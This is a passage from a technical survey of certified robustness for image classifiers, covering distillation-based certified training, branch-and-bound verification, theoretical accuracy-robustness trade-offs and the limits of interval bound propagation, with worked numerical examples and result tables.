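$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{ver}}$$

P is the set of probabilities a network gives to the labels, and x_adv is the point that a PGD attack on the student finds. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The student therefore learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The verified loss still uses the true label and the student's own bounds, so the teacher does not affect it.

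Suppose that for an attacked picture of a dog, the teacher's target probabilities are 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat, while the student's are 0.95 and 0.05. Ordinary adversarial training would raise the dog score, because cross-entropy with a fixed label always falls as the margin between the two scores grows. Under distillation, the gradient of the loss with respect to the dog score is 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15, so training lowers the score. The loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the training problem smoother, although they have no proof that this improves certification.

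Unlike the attack loss, the distillation term can exceed the true worst-case loss. For example, if the student gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 throughout the ball, its worst-case loss is 0.01. But if the teacher's probabilities for the same image are 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence can be 0.78. This doesn't affect the certificates, because a verifier checks them separately.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) distils features, the values of the last hidden layer, instead of probabilities. The training loss, CC-Dist, adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss. For each feature, CC-Dist shrinks the IBP interval towards the student's value at the attacked point, so that each end keeps a fraction α of its original distance from that value. It then penalises the squared distance between the teacher's value on the original image and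 the farther end of the shrunken interval.

For example, suppose the teacher's value is 1.0, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and the IBP interval runs from 0 to 2.5. With α = 0.1, the interval shrinks to 0.72 to 0.97, and the penalty is (1.0 − 0.72)² = 0.078. With α = 0, the penalty depends only on the attack and is 0.04, while with α = 1 it is (2.5 − 1.0)² = 2.25. α therefore balances the attack against the bound in the distillation term, as it does in the classification loss.

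De Palma compared robust teachers with conventionally trained ones and found that the teacher must be robust. The student also has to learn from attacked images. In an experiment without a verified loss, Melis and colleagues trained a student to match a robust teacher's probabilities on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images only. At a radius of 2/255, the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.4% and the student's was 30.7%. Another student, trained to match the teacher's probabilities on attacked images, reached 73.6%.

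Training with distillation still needs the verified loss. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed when the verified loss had too little weight. De Palma found a similar limit for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Stronger distillation kept raising clean accuracy but eventually reduced certified accuracy.

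### Certifying the finished network

The final verifier can take minutes per image, which is too slow for a training loop. It usually uses branch and bound, which starts by computing a quick lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the image is certified, and if an attack finds a misclassified point, the image is not robust. Otherwise, the method picks a ReLU that could be on or off and splits the problem into one case for each state. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds are tighter. The method repeats these steps for every case that remains undecided.

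A network with margin 0.4 + relu(x) − relu(x), for x between −0.5 and 1.5, needs one split to certify. The true margin is always 0.4, but IBP gives a lower bound of −1.1 and the backward calculation gives −0.1, so neither proves that the margin is positive. If the first ReLU is off, x is at most 0, so the second is off too and the margin is 0.4. If the first ReLU is on, x is at least 0, so the second is on too and the margin is 0.4 + x − x = 0.4. The two cases cover the whole interval, so the certificate is complete.

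Splitting eventually fixes the state of every ReLU, so a verifier that uses it is complete, meaning that it settles every case given enough time. The worst-case running time of complete verifiers is still exponential in the number of ReLUs. Splitting is useful when it decides many cases after a few steps, and certified training favours networks where this happens.

A complete search can also find errors that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after a PGD attack with a radius of 0.1, run for 200 steps from each of ten starting points. A complete search found a perturbation within that radius that made the network label the image a 2.

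Each image has a time limit for verification. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds, so checking 10,000 images one after another could take 69 days if every image used the full time. A timeout means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Gowal and colleagues, who used a different complete method with the same time limit, tried a bound that takes less compute after a timeout and counted the image as vulnerable if that also failed. Certified accuracy is then still a valid lower bound, but it depends on the verifier, the hardware and the time limit as well as the network. At most 58 of 10,000 images timed out in their reported results, so certified accuracy could be too low by at most 0.58 percentage points.

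For adversarially trained networks, measured certified accuracy can depend mostly on verifier timeouts. Melis and colleagues reported approximately zero certified accuracy for their teachers because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures are weak evidence, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a certifiable share of up to 26%. De Palma tested 500 images per teacher and certified 17.4% of them on TinyImageNet, but only 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. The CIFAR-10 teacher still classified 73.3% of the full test set correctly under AutoAttack, so it remains unknown whether its predictions are robust for most images. The corresponding figures for the student were 64.4% certified and 70.7% correct under AutoAttack.

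## Whether robustness itself costs accuracy

Certified training lowers clean accuracy partly because its bounds are loose, but some of the drop might remain even with perfect attacks and exact verification. If the most accurate classifier for a task relies on features that an attacker can change, a robust classifier cannot use them and will make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

### Features that an attacker can flip

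*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a distribution on which every classifier faces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input value equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d values is ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The first value predicts the label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak value matches the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.06 cannot change the sign of the first value, but can subtract 0.06y from every weak value. The average then has mean −0.03y, and its sign matches the label only 0.1% of the time.

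Tsipras and colleagues prove that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), even if it combines the two kinds of feature.

The proof uses the attack just described, which gives the weak values the distribution they have in the opposite class. An attacked example whose first value is right therefore looks like an unperturbed example of the opposite class whose first value is wrong, and vice versa. The classifier labels an attacked example correctly only if it would mislabel its unperturbed look-alike. Let a be its error rate on unperturbed examples whose first value is right, and b its error rate on those whose first value is wrong. Then

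$$\text{clean error}=pa+(1-p)b\le\delta,\qquad \text{robust accuracy}\le(1-p)a+pb\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The last step holds because p is at least ½, so each term is at most p/(1 − p) times the matching term of the clean error.

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the first value. More data cannot raise these limits, because the theorem also covers classifiers built with full knowledge of the distribution. A smaller attack radius can help, since at ε = 0.01 the average of the weak values keeps a mean of 0.02y under attack and is still right 97.7% of the time.

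In this construction, a robust classifier must keep the original label on an attacked example, even though someone who knew the distribution would almost always give that example the opposite label. For images, by contrast, researchers usually assume that no allowed change alters the correct label. Tsipras and colleagues reply that classifiers beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using features that people ignore. If so, training for robustness would prevent classifiers from using those features.

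They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by ε.

### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, the share of inputs on which an attack can succeed, into two parts:

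robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. In the first section's invented test of 100 images, the clean error is 20% and the boundary error is between 18% and 25%.

TRADES, their training method, has a separate loss term for each part. For two classes and a classifier that predicts the sign of a score f(x), it minimises the average of

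$$\phi\big(y f(x)\big)+\max_{x'}\ \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

where φ is a decreasing loss such as the logistic loss and x′ ranges over the perturbation set. The first term lowers the clean error. The second, which does not use the label, is large when an attack can push the score towards or past zero. A smaller λ gives more weight to robustness.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate on intervals of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the labels and has no clean error. But an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring interval, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%, which is the best possible.

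The equation above holds for every classifier and does not force either error to be positive, so the trade-off in this example comes from the labels. If gaps wider than 2ε separated the intervals, a classifier with boundaries in the middle of the gaps would have zero error of both kinds.

### Classes that lie far apart

Image classes do seem to have such gaps. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, using datasets that included Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

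| Dataset | Twice the attack radius, 2ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All these distances exceed 2ε, but Yang and colleagues first excluded a few images from the last two datasets, such as duplicates with conflicting labels.

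Yang and colleagues then prove that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is right on every input and every perturbation of it up to size r. The classifier assigns an input to the class with the nearest member, which works because an input perturbed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

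The measurements cannot support that conclusion for unseen images, because data from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would also pass the test. Among 50,000 examples drawn from it with the numbers above, the closest two of opposite classes would be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the attack radius. Some classifier is therefore accurate and robust on all 50,000, but on new examples no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy. Large ℓ∞ distances are easy to get in high dimensions, since two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 steps out of 255.

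Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They also argue that Tsipras and colleagues' theorem needs a radius larger than the separation in real data. But the theorem compares the radius ε with η, the average shift of a single weak feature, which the distance between two images does not measure.

The theorem also does not show how to learn the classifier, which requires access to every possible member of each class, including the test images. A training set contains only a sample of each class, and a test image far from every training image of the wrong classes may be even farther from the training images of its own class.

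Yang and colleagues' robust networks did much better on training images than on test images, as Schmidt and colleagues had also found on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the training methods and tried adding dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout had a clean accuracy of 96.7%. At least part of the original TRADES network's loss of clean accuracy was therefore avoidable.

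### A cost that more data can remove

Robust training can reduce clean accuracy even when the model class contains a perfectly accurate and robust model. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this for linear regression without label noise. The result assumes that perturbations never change the right answer and that training picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

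This happens in their three-dimensional example if, for instance, the true weights are (2, 0, 2) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 2. Ordinary training returns (0, 0, 2). Adding the perturbed input (1, 1, 0), also with target 2, forces the first two weights to sum to 2, and the shortest solution becomes (1, 1, 2). This fits the perturbed input but moves the second weight from its correct value of 0 to 1.

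The change can raise or lower the error, depending on how much each input value varies. Suppose the values are uncorrelated and the mean squares of the first two are 1 and 10. Adding the perturbed input then raises the average squared error on new inputs from 1·2² = 4 under ordinary training to 1·1² + 10·1² = 11. If both mean squares were 1, the error would fall from 4 to 2.

A second training input (0, 1, 0), with target 0, removes the problem by fixing the second weight at zero. Adding the perturbed input then gives exactly the true weights and reduces the error from 4 to 0.

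Unlabelled data can also help. In robust self-training, an ordinarily trained model labels extra inputs, and robust training then uses them along with the original data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in their regression setting, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error. In the example with one training input, suppose the allowed perturbation adds (1, 1, −1) to any input. Robust self-training then finds the weights whose predictions are unaffected by this perturbation and stay as close as possible to the ordinary model's. These weights are about (1.82, 0.18, 2), with an error of 0.36.

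On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. The extra images also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training, from 95.2% to 96.4%. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and PGD training therefore narrowed from 7.9 to 4.6 points.

The evidence on how the amount of labelled data affects the accuracy cost of robustness is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the cost on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when data are scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and that the cost appears only with larger training sets. Both findings could be correct if the cost first rises and then falls as data increase. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and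 colleagues in which the cost follows this pattern for weak attackers, eventually reaching zero, but persists even with unlimited data for attackers strong enough to change the right answer.

### Exact trade-off curves

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate the whole trade-off for a regression problem with unlimited data. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the target is θ₀·x plus noise of variance σ², and the attacker has an ℓ2 radius of ε. For weights θ, the clean error R and the error under attack A are

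$$R=\sigma^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2,\qquad A=R+2\epsilon\|\theta\|_2\sqrt{\frac{2R}{\pi}}+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$$

The second formula holds because the attacker adds ε‖θ‖₂ to the absolute error on each example, and the absolute error averages √(2R/π).

An attacker can change the prediction less when the weights are shorter, so every optimal compromise between clean error and error under attack is a scaled-down copy of θ₀. With ‖θ₀‖₂ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true weights have a clean error of 1 and an error under attack of 2.05. Multiplying them by 0.52 minimises the error under attack, at 1.76, but raises the clean error to 1.23.

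The trade-off depends on label noise. With σ = 0 and the same radius, the true weights minimise both errors, and the formulas give a trade-off only for radii above about 0.8. This does not contradict Raghunathan and colleagues' result, because the two results allow different attacks. Javanmard and colleagues' attacker can move an input to a point where θ₀·x has a different value, while the model still has to predict the original target.

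In this model too, the effect of adversarial training depends on the amount of data. With fewer examples than parameters, a moderate training radius lowers the clean error, because adversarial training shrinks the weights, which also limits the damage from noise in the data. With ten times as many examples as parameters, the clean error barely falls before it starts to rise with the radius.

For two Gaussian classes, whether robustness reduces accuracy depends on the norm used to measure the attack. Suppose the first input value has mean y, 100 others have mean 0.2y, and all have independent noise with standard deviation 1. The most accurate classifier uses every value and is right 98.7% of the time on clean inputs, but only 0.7% of the time under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.5. The best linear classifier under that attack uses only the first value, with 69.1% robust accuracy and 84.1% clean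 accuracy. An ℓ2 attack creates no trade-off for linear classifiers because, as on separable data, it does not change which weight direction is best.

### Models that are too small

A trade-off can also arise because the model is too simple to represent a robust classifier, an explanation that Raghunathan and colleagues credit to Nakkiran. For example, suppose the first two inputs are independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1, the label is their product, and a third input is 0.1 times the label. A linear classifier can use the third input to get every example right, but an ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.2 can flip that input's sign. Without the third input, no linear classifier can get more than three of the four combinations right, so robustness lowers a linear classifier's clean accuracy to 75%. A network that multiplies the first two inputs has 100% clean and robust accuracy.

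The law of robustness describes how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy data smoothly. It measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the distance the input moves. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n examples with d input values and a model with p parameters. If the model's mean squared training error is below the noise level by an amount s, then, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

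$$s\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The law assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of the inputs is rarely far from its average. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L typically deviates from its average by only about L/√d, so it is unlikely to fit the random noise in n labels. The probability that it does is at most about exp(−s²nd/L²), ignoring constants. The number of meaningfully different functions that a model with p parameters can represent is roughly exponential in p. One of them can be expected to fit the noise only if p is at least about s²nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

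For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million. With 1.5 million parameters, the square root of nd divided by the number of parameters is about 10, and keeping it near 1 takes about 154 million parameters. These figures show only how the requirement scales. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with a factor of 1/512 in the proven bound, which reduces the 10 to less than 0.02 for Gaussian inputs of typical length 1.

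The law does not prove that robustness lowers clean accuracy. It applies to models that fit the noise in their training labels, and the most accurate predictor does not fit that noise. Also, a high Lipschitz constant means only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from any decision boundary or real image.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption about the inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting lower bound grows as n^(1/d). For n = 50,000 images with d = 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and doubling it would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images.

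More and colleagues try to connect the law to robust generalisation, which they say Bubeck and Sellke called a "fantastic open problem". They prove that for a model with Lipschitz constant L and an ℓ2 attack of radius ε, the robust error on new data exceeds the robust training error by at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\text{clean training error}}+L\epsilon\big)^2$$

where σ² is the noise level and the errors are mean squares. No model can predict the noise in new labels, so its error there is at least σ². On the training set, an attack can add at most Lε to each absolute error. With σ² = 0.25, a training error of 0.01, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.2² = 0.21.

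The bound is even larger at ε = 0, where it is 0.24, so it reflects ordinary overfitting to noisy labels and does not explain why robust models overfit more. More and colleagues' results also do not depend directly on the number of parameters, so they do not show whether larger networks would close the gap.

### Telling the explanations apart

The accuracy gap is the difference in clean accuracy between the best ordinary classifier and the best robust one that training can find. The three explanations predict different changes in this gap.

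| Source of the cost | Examples | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger model, with plenty of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data distribution | Tsipras and colleagues' weak features, Zhang and colleagues' alternating intervals, Javanmard and colleagues' noisy regression | Levels off above zero | None |
| Too little data | Raghunathan and colleagues' regression | Falls to zero | None needed |
| Too simple a model | The product of two inputs | Levels off above zero | Falls to zero |

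Distinguishing the three causes would require more data and a larger network, with the perturbation set held fixed. The improvement from 500,000 extra images shows that a lack of data explains part of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. The remaining 4.6 points could come from any of the three causes, or from training that failed to find the best network.

Finding one classifier could establish that robustness at a given radius need not reduce accuracy on a given distribution. The classifier would have to match the best ordinary classifier's accuracy on new images and have certificates at that radius for nearly all the images it labels correctly. High accuracy under attack would be weaker evidence. Failing to find such a classifier would not prove that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. That would take a proof about the distribution itself, and nobody can write down the distribution of photographs.

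## What loose bounds add to the cost

A classifier can be certified only if it is robust and the available bounds can prove it. Most certified training relies on interval bound propagation (IBP), the loosest bound in common use. To make robustness provable, certified training may therefore give up some accuracy that a robust classifier could keep if better bounds were available.

### What intervals can represent

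IBP can give very different bounds for two networks that compute the same function. For example, relu(1 − x) − relu(−x) and relu(1 − relu(x)) both compute the function that is 1 for x below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 from there. For x between −1 and 1, the true outputs run from 0 to 1. IBP gives −1 to 2 for the first network and 0 to 1 for the second.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that a network with nearly tight intervals always exists. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and let γ > 0 be any tolerance. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the set,

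$$[\,l+\gamma,\;u-\gamma\,]\ \subseteq\ n^{\sharp}(B)\ \subseteq\ [\,l-\gamma,\;u+\gamma\,]$$

Here l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the interval that IBP computes for the network. Suppose a complete verifier proves that a classifier's margins stay above 0.01 throughout the perturbation sets of 9,000 images. Applying the theorem to those margins with γ = 0.005 gives another network that IBP alone certifies on the same images. IBP therefore does not limit certified accuracy if networks can be of any size.

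The proof constructs a network too large to use. It cuts the range of f into slices of height γ/2 and builds each slice from bumps over boxes on a fine grid. Clipping keeps interval errors from spreading between slices. With ten grid steps per input value, an image with 3,072 values has about 10⁵⁵⁹⁰ such boxes. Baader and colleagues leave open how small the network could be and whether training can find it.

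An impossibility theorem in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) seems to contradict this result. The theorem concerns three points on a line: −2 and 2 with label −1, and 0 with label +1. Balls around these points do not overlap if their radius is below 1. Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove that no ReLU network, whatever its size, allows IBP to certify all three points at every radius below 1.

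Such a network would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so its output would be zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network gives the same output at two inputs, IBP's output interval for some range strictly between them contains that output. Here that output is zero and the range lies in a ball around 0 of radius less than 1, so IBP cannot certify that ball.

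The two theorems agree because they choose the network at different stages. For any single radius r below 1, the network

1 − relu(c(x − r)) − relu(c(−x − r))

works if c is large enough. With r = 0.9 and c = 10, both units are zero throughout the ball around 0, so IBP gives a lower bound of 1 there. In the balls around −2 and 2, one unit is at least 2 and the output is at most −1. But c must exceed 1/(2 − 2r), which is 5 for r = 0.9 and 50 for r = 0.99, so no single network covers every radius. Baader and colleagues' theorem does not promise one either. As r approaches 1, the true minimum over the ball around 0 approaches zero and falls below any fixed tolerance γ.

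Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks, but image benchmarks use radii far below the critical radius. In Yang and colleagues' measurements of CIFAR-10, balls around the closest training images of different classes touch at a radius of 0.106, more than three times the usual 8/255.

A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues applies at smaller radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, with labels alternating between 1 and −1, where the network's output at each point must equal the label. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot certify any one-hidden-layer ReLU network on 2/α + 5 or more such points, with 2/α rounded up. At α = 0.1, this rules out certification on 25 or more points. One-hidden-layer networks can be robust on any number of these points, but they need more units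 each time the function changes direction, and IBP adds up the units' interval widths even where their effects would cancel.

### What tight intervals demand of the weights

Training has to find weights for which the intervals are tight. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this with propagation tightness, the width of the smallest box that contains all true outputs divided by the width of IBP's box. For a network of two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, and an input box of radius ε in every direction, the tightness of output i is

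$$\tau_i=\frac{\big(|W_2W_1|\,\boldsymbol\epsilon\big)_i}{\big(|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\boldsymbol\epsilon\big)_i}$$

where the vertical bars take absolute values entry by entry. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact. The numerator lets positive and negative contributions cancel before taking absolute values, and the denominator does not. In the earlier example of relu(x) − relu(x) with both units on, τ is 0. The single gradient step in that section raised it to about 0.12.

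IBP is exact for every box only if all paths from a given input to a given output through the hidden units have the same sign. If a network meets this condition and has no zero weights, the signs of one row and one column of a 10-by-10 matrix W₂W₁ determine all the others, so only 19 of the 100 signs are free. Such a network cannot compute both the sum and the difference of two inputs. A network with some zero weights can do so with exact intervals, because a separate hidden unit for each input leaves only one path from each input to each output. Extra width therefore makes tight bounds easier to achieve.

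With random starting weights, the bounds are far from tight. For two linear layers with d hidden units between them, Mao and colleagues calculate that the ratio of expected widths is about √(π/(2d)), which is 0.056 for 500 units. Tightness falls exponentially with the number of layers. Rescaling the starting weights does not help, because it changes both widths by the same factor.

Mao and colleagues also prove, for deep linear networks, that a small step that lowers the part of the IBP loss due to the perturbation does not reduce tightness. The theorem assumes that changes in the weights alter IBP's interval widths by a larger proportion than the true widths. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because a step that shrinks the intervals then shrinks IBP's proportionally more. Their experiments with ReLU networks provide stronger evidence. As the training radius grew, IBP training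 raised tightness to 0.98, almost exact, while training against a PGD attack hardly changed it.

The table shows their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. COLT trains with tighter relaxations and no intervals, and IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an attack. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences mean little.

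| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

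At 2/255, IBP-R had 15 points more clean accuracy than IBP and 11 points more certified accuracy. Robustness cannot explain IBP's lower clean accuracy here, because IBP-R was provably robust on more images. IBP made the intervals much tighter than a strong verifier needs at this radius. At 8/255, the methods with looser intervals still had higher clean accuracy, but lower certified accuracy.

In SABR, tightness depended mainly on the size of the small box and hardly on the attack radius. Shrinking the box raised both clean and certified accuracy until tightness fell below about 0.5. This helps explain why losses that do not cover the whole ball can produce better certified networks.

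With IBP training at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP certified peaked at a depth of seven layers but kept rising with width, by smaller and smaller amounts, up to 16 times the standard width. On test images, doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy from 62.8% to 63.3%. At 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy fell from 34.2% to 34.0% with the extra width, although Mao and colleagues write that extra width helped in all settings.

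### The paradox of certified training

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) shows that training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks in practice. Tighter bounds should help if loose intervals force the weights into a restrictive form. The paper also states as a theorem that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse on the training set, because at the looser bound's best weights, the tighter bound certifies every example that the looser one does.

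They compared five bounds. DeepZ encloses each ReLU that could be on or off between two parallel lines. CROWN uses the same upper line but chooses between two lower ones. hBox uses IBP's limits for these undecided ReLUs but keeps exact linear relations elsewhere, which makes it strictly tighter than IBP. The CROWN-IBP variant here uses the CROWN-IBP bound throughout training instead of switching to IBP. The tightness score below summarises how many images each bound certified, over a range of radii, on one conventionally trained network. The other figures are certified accuracies for networks trained and certified with the same bound.

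| Bound | Tightness score | Jumps | High sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | No | No | 86.8% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | Yes | No | 83.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | Yes | Yes | 75.4% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | No | Yes | 69.8% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | Yes | Yes | 70.2% | 23.4% | Out of memory |

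Jovanović and colleagues attribute the poor results to the shape of the training loss. Some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. One example is the output relu(x + w) + 1, with a single weight w and x between −1 and 1. When w is between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP's lower bound is also 1. CROWN bounds the relu from below with the line 0 when w is at most 0, which also gives 1. When w is positive, it uses the line x + w, which gives a lower bound of only w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, and the gradient just before the drop does not reflect it.

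Their other explanation is that some bounds are more sensitive to changes in the weights. They move the first layer's weights a distance t along the gradient and write the resulting bound as a ratio of two polynomials in t. For IBP and hBox, the bound consists of straight pieces. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope of the upper line over a ReLU is u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper limits of the unit's input. This ratio depends on the weights, and later layers combine many such ratios. With three linear layers of 100 units, the upper limit on the polynomials' degree is 60,000. A degree that high allows many poor local optima, but the actual degree may be lower, and a ratio of high degree can still be almost straight.

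Comparing the five bounds cannot isolate a cause because they differ in several ways, but Jovanović and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the jumps separately. They loosened IBP by widening its intervals before every ReLU layer, either by a fixed amount or by a smaller, varying amount that made the bound jump. With a fixed widening of 1.5, certified accuracy on MNIST was 77.3%. The version with the fewest jumps reached 79.6%, since its intervals were tighter. With a thousand times as many jumps, accuracy was only 11.3%, about what a classifier gets by always predicting the digit 1. Frequent jumps can therefore ruin training, but the benefit of tighter intervals outweighs the harm from a few jumps.

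Jovanović and colleagues tried modifying existing bounds to remove the jumps, but none of the modified bounds did better than IBP. One change made CROWN continuous but much looser.

### Smoothing the loss

Another remedy keeps the tight bound and changes the optimisation. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over Gaussian noise added to the current weights. This average has no jumps, and nearby drops affect its slope. In the CROWN example, the bound has zero slope at w = −0.1, but smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives a slope of about −2.3. Training to raise the bound therefore moves w away from the drop.

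The work tests two ways to estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss. Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration (PGPE) uses only loss values at randomly shifted weights, so it can train with bounds that have no usable gradient. Randomized Gradient Smoothing (RGS) scales better to large networks. Both improved training with tight bounds, which supports the view that optimisation causes much of the paradox.

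Mixing bounds can also help. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, retuned existing methods on a common seven-layer network. The usual form of CROWN-IBP certified 57.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, and IBP certified 56.0%. At 8/255, IBP certified more, with 35.3% against 32.6% for CROWN-IBP. They nevertheless conclude, citing the work on smoothing, that the interval bound remains the most effective for training.

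### Bounding several units together

Even with perfect optimisation, bounds that treat each ReLU separately would still be limited in how tight they can be. For x and y between 0 and 1, the network relu(x − y) + relu(y) computes the larger of the two inputs, so its output never exceeds 1. IBP gives an upper bound of 2 because it adds the separate maximums of the two units, which are both 1.

The tightest convex bound on the first unit alone improves this to 1.5. The unit's input x − y runs from −1 to 1, and its outputs at the two ends are 0 and 1. Any convex region that contains both of these points also contains their midpoint, where the input is 0 and the output is ½. The second unit adds 1 when x = y = 1, which brings the total to 1.5.

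A multi-neuron relaxation bounds both units together. It can use the fact that x − y cannot be positive when y is 1, which gives the exact limit of 1. Jovanović and colleagues consider such relaxations too computationally demanding for training, but verifiers can use them after training. MN-BaB, the verifier in both benchmarks by Mao and colleagues, combines multi-neuron relaxations with branch and bound.

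Multi-neuron relaxations have limits too. Froese and colleagues proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any factor is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, any bound that can always be computed efficiently must be very loose on some networks. This matters less for certified training, which only has to find one accurate network that is easy to verify.

### What better bounds could recover

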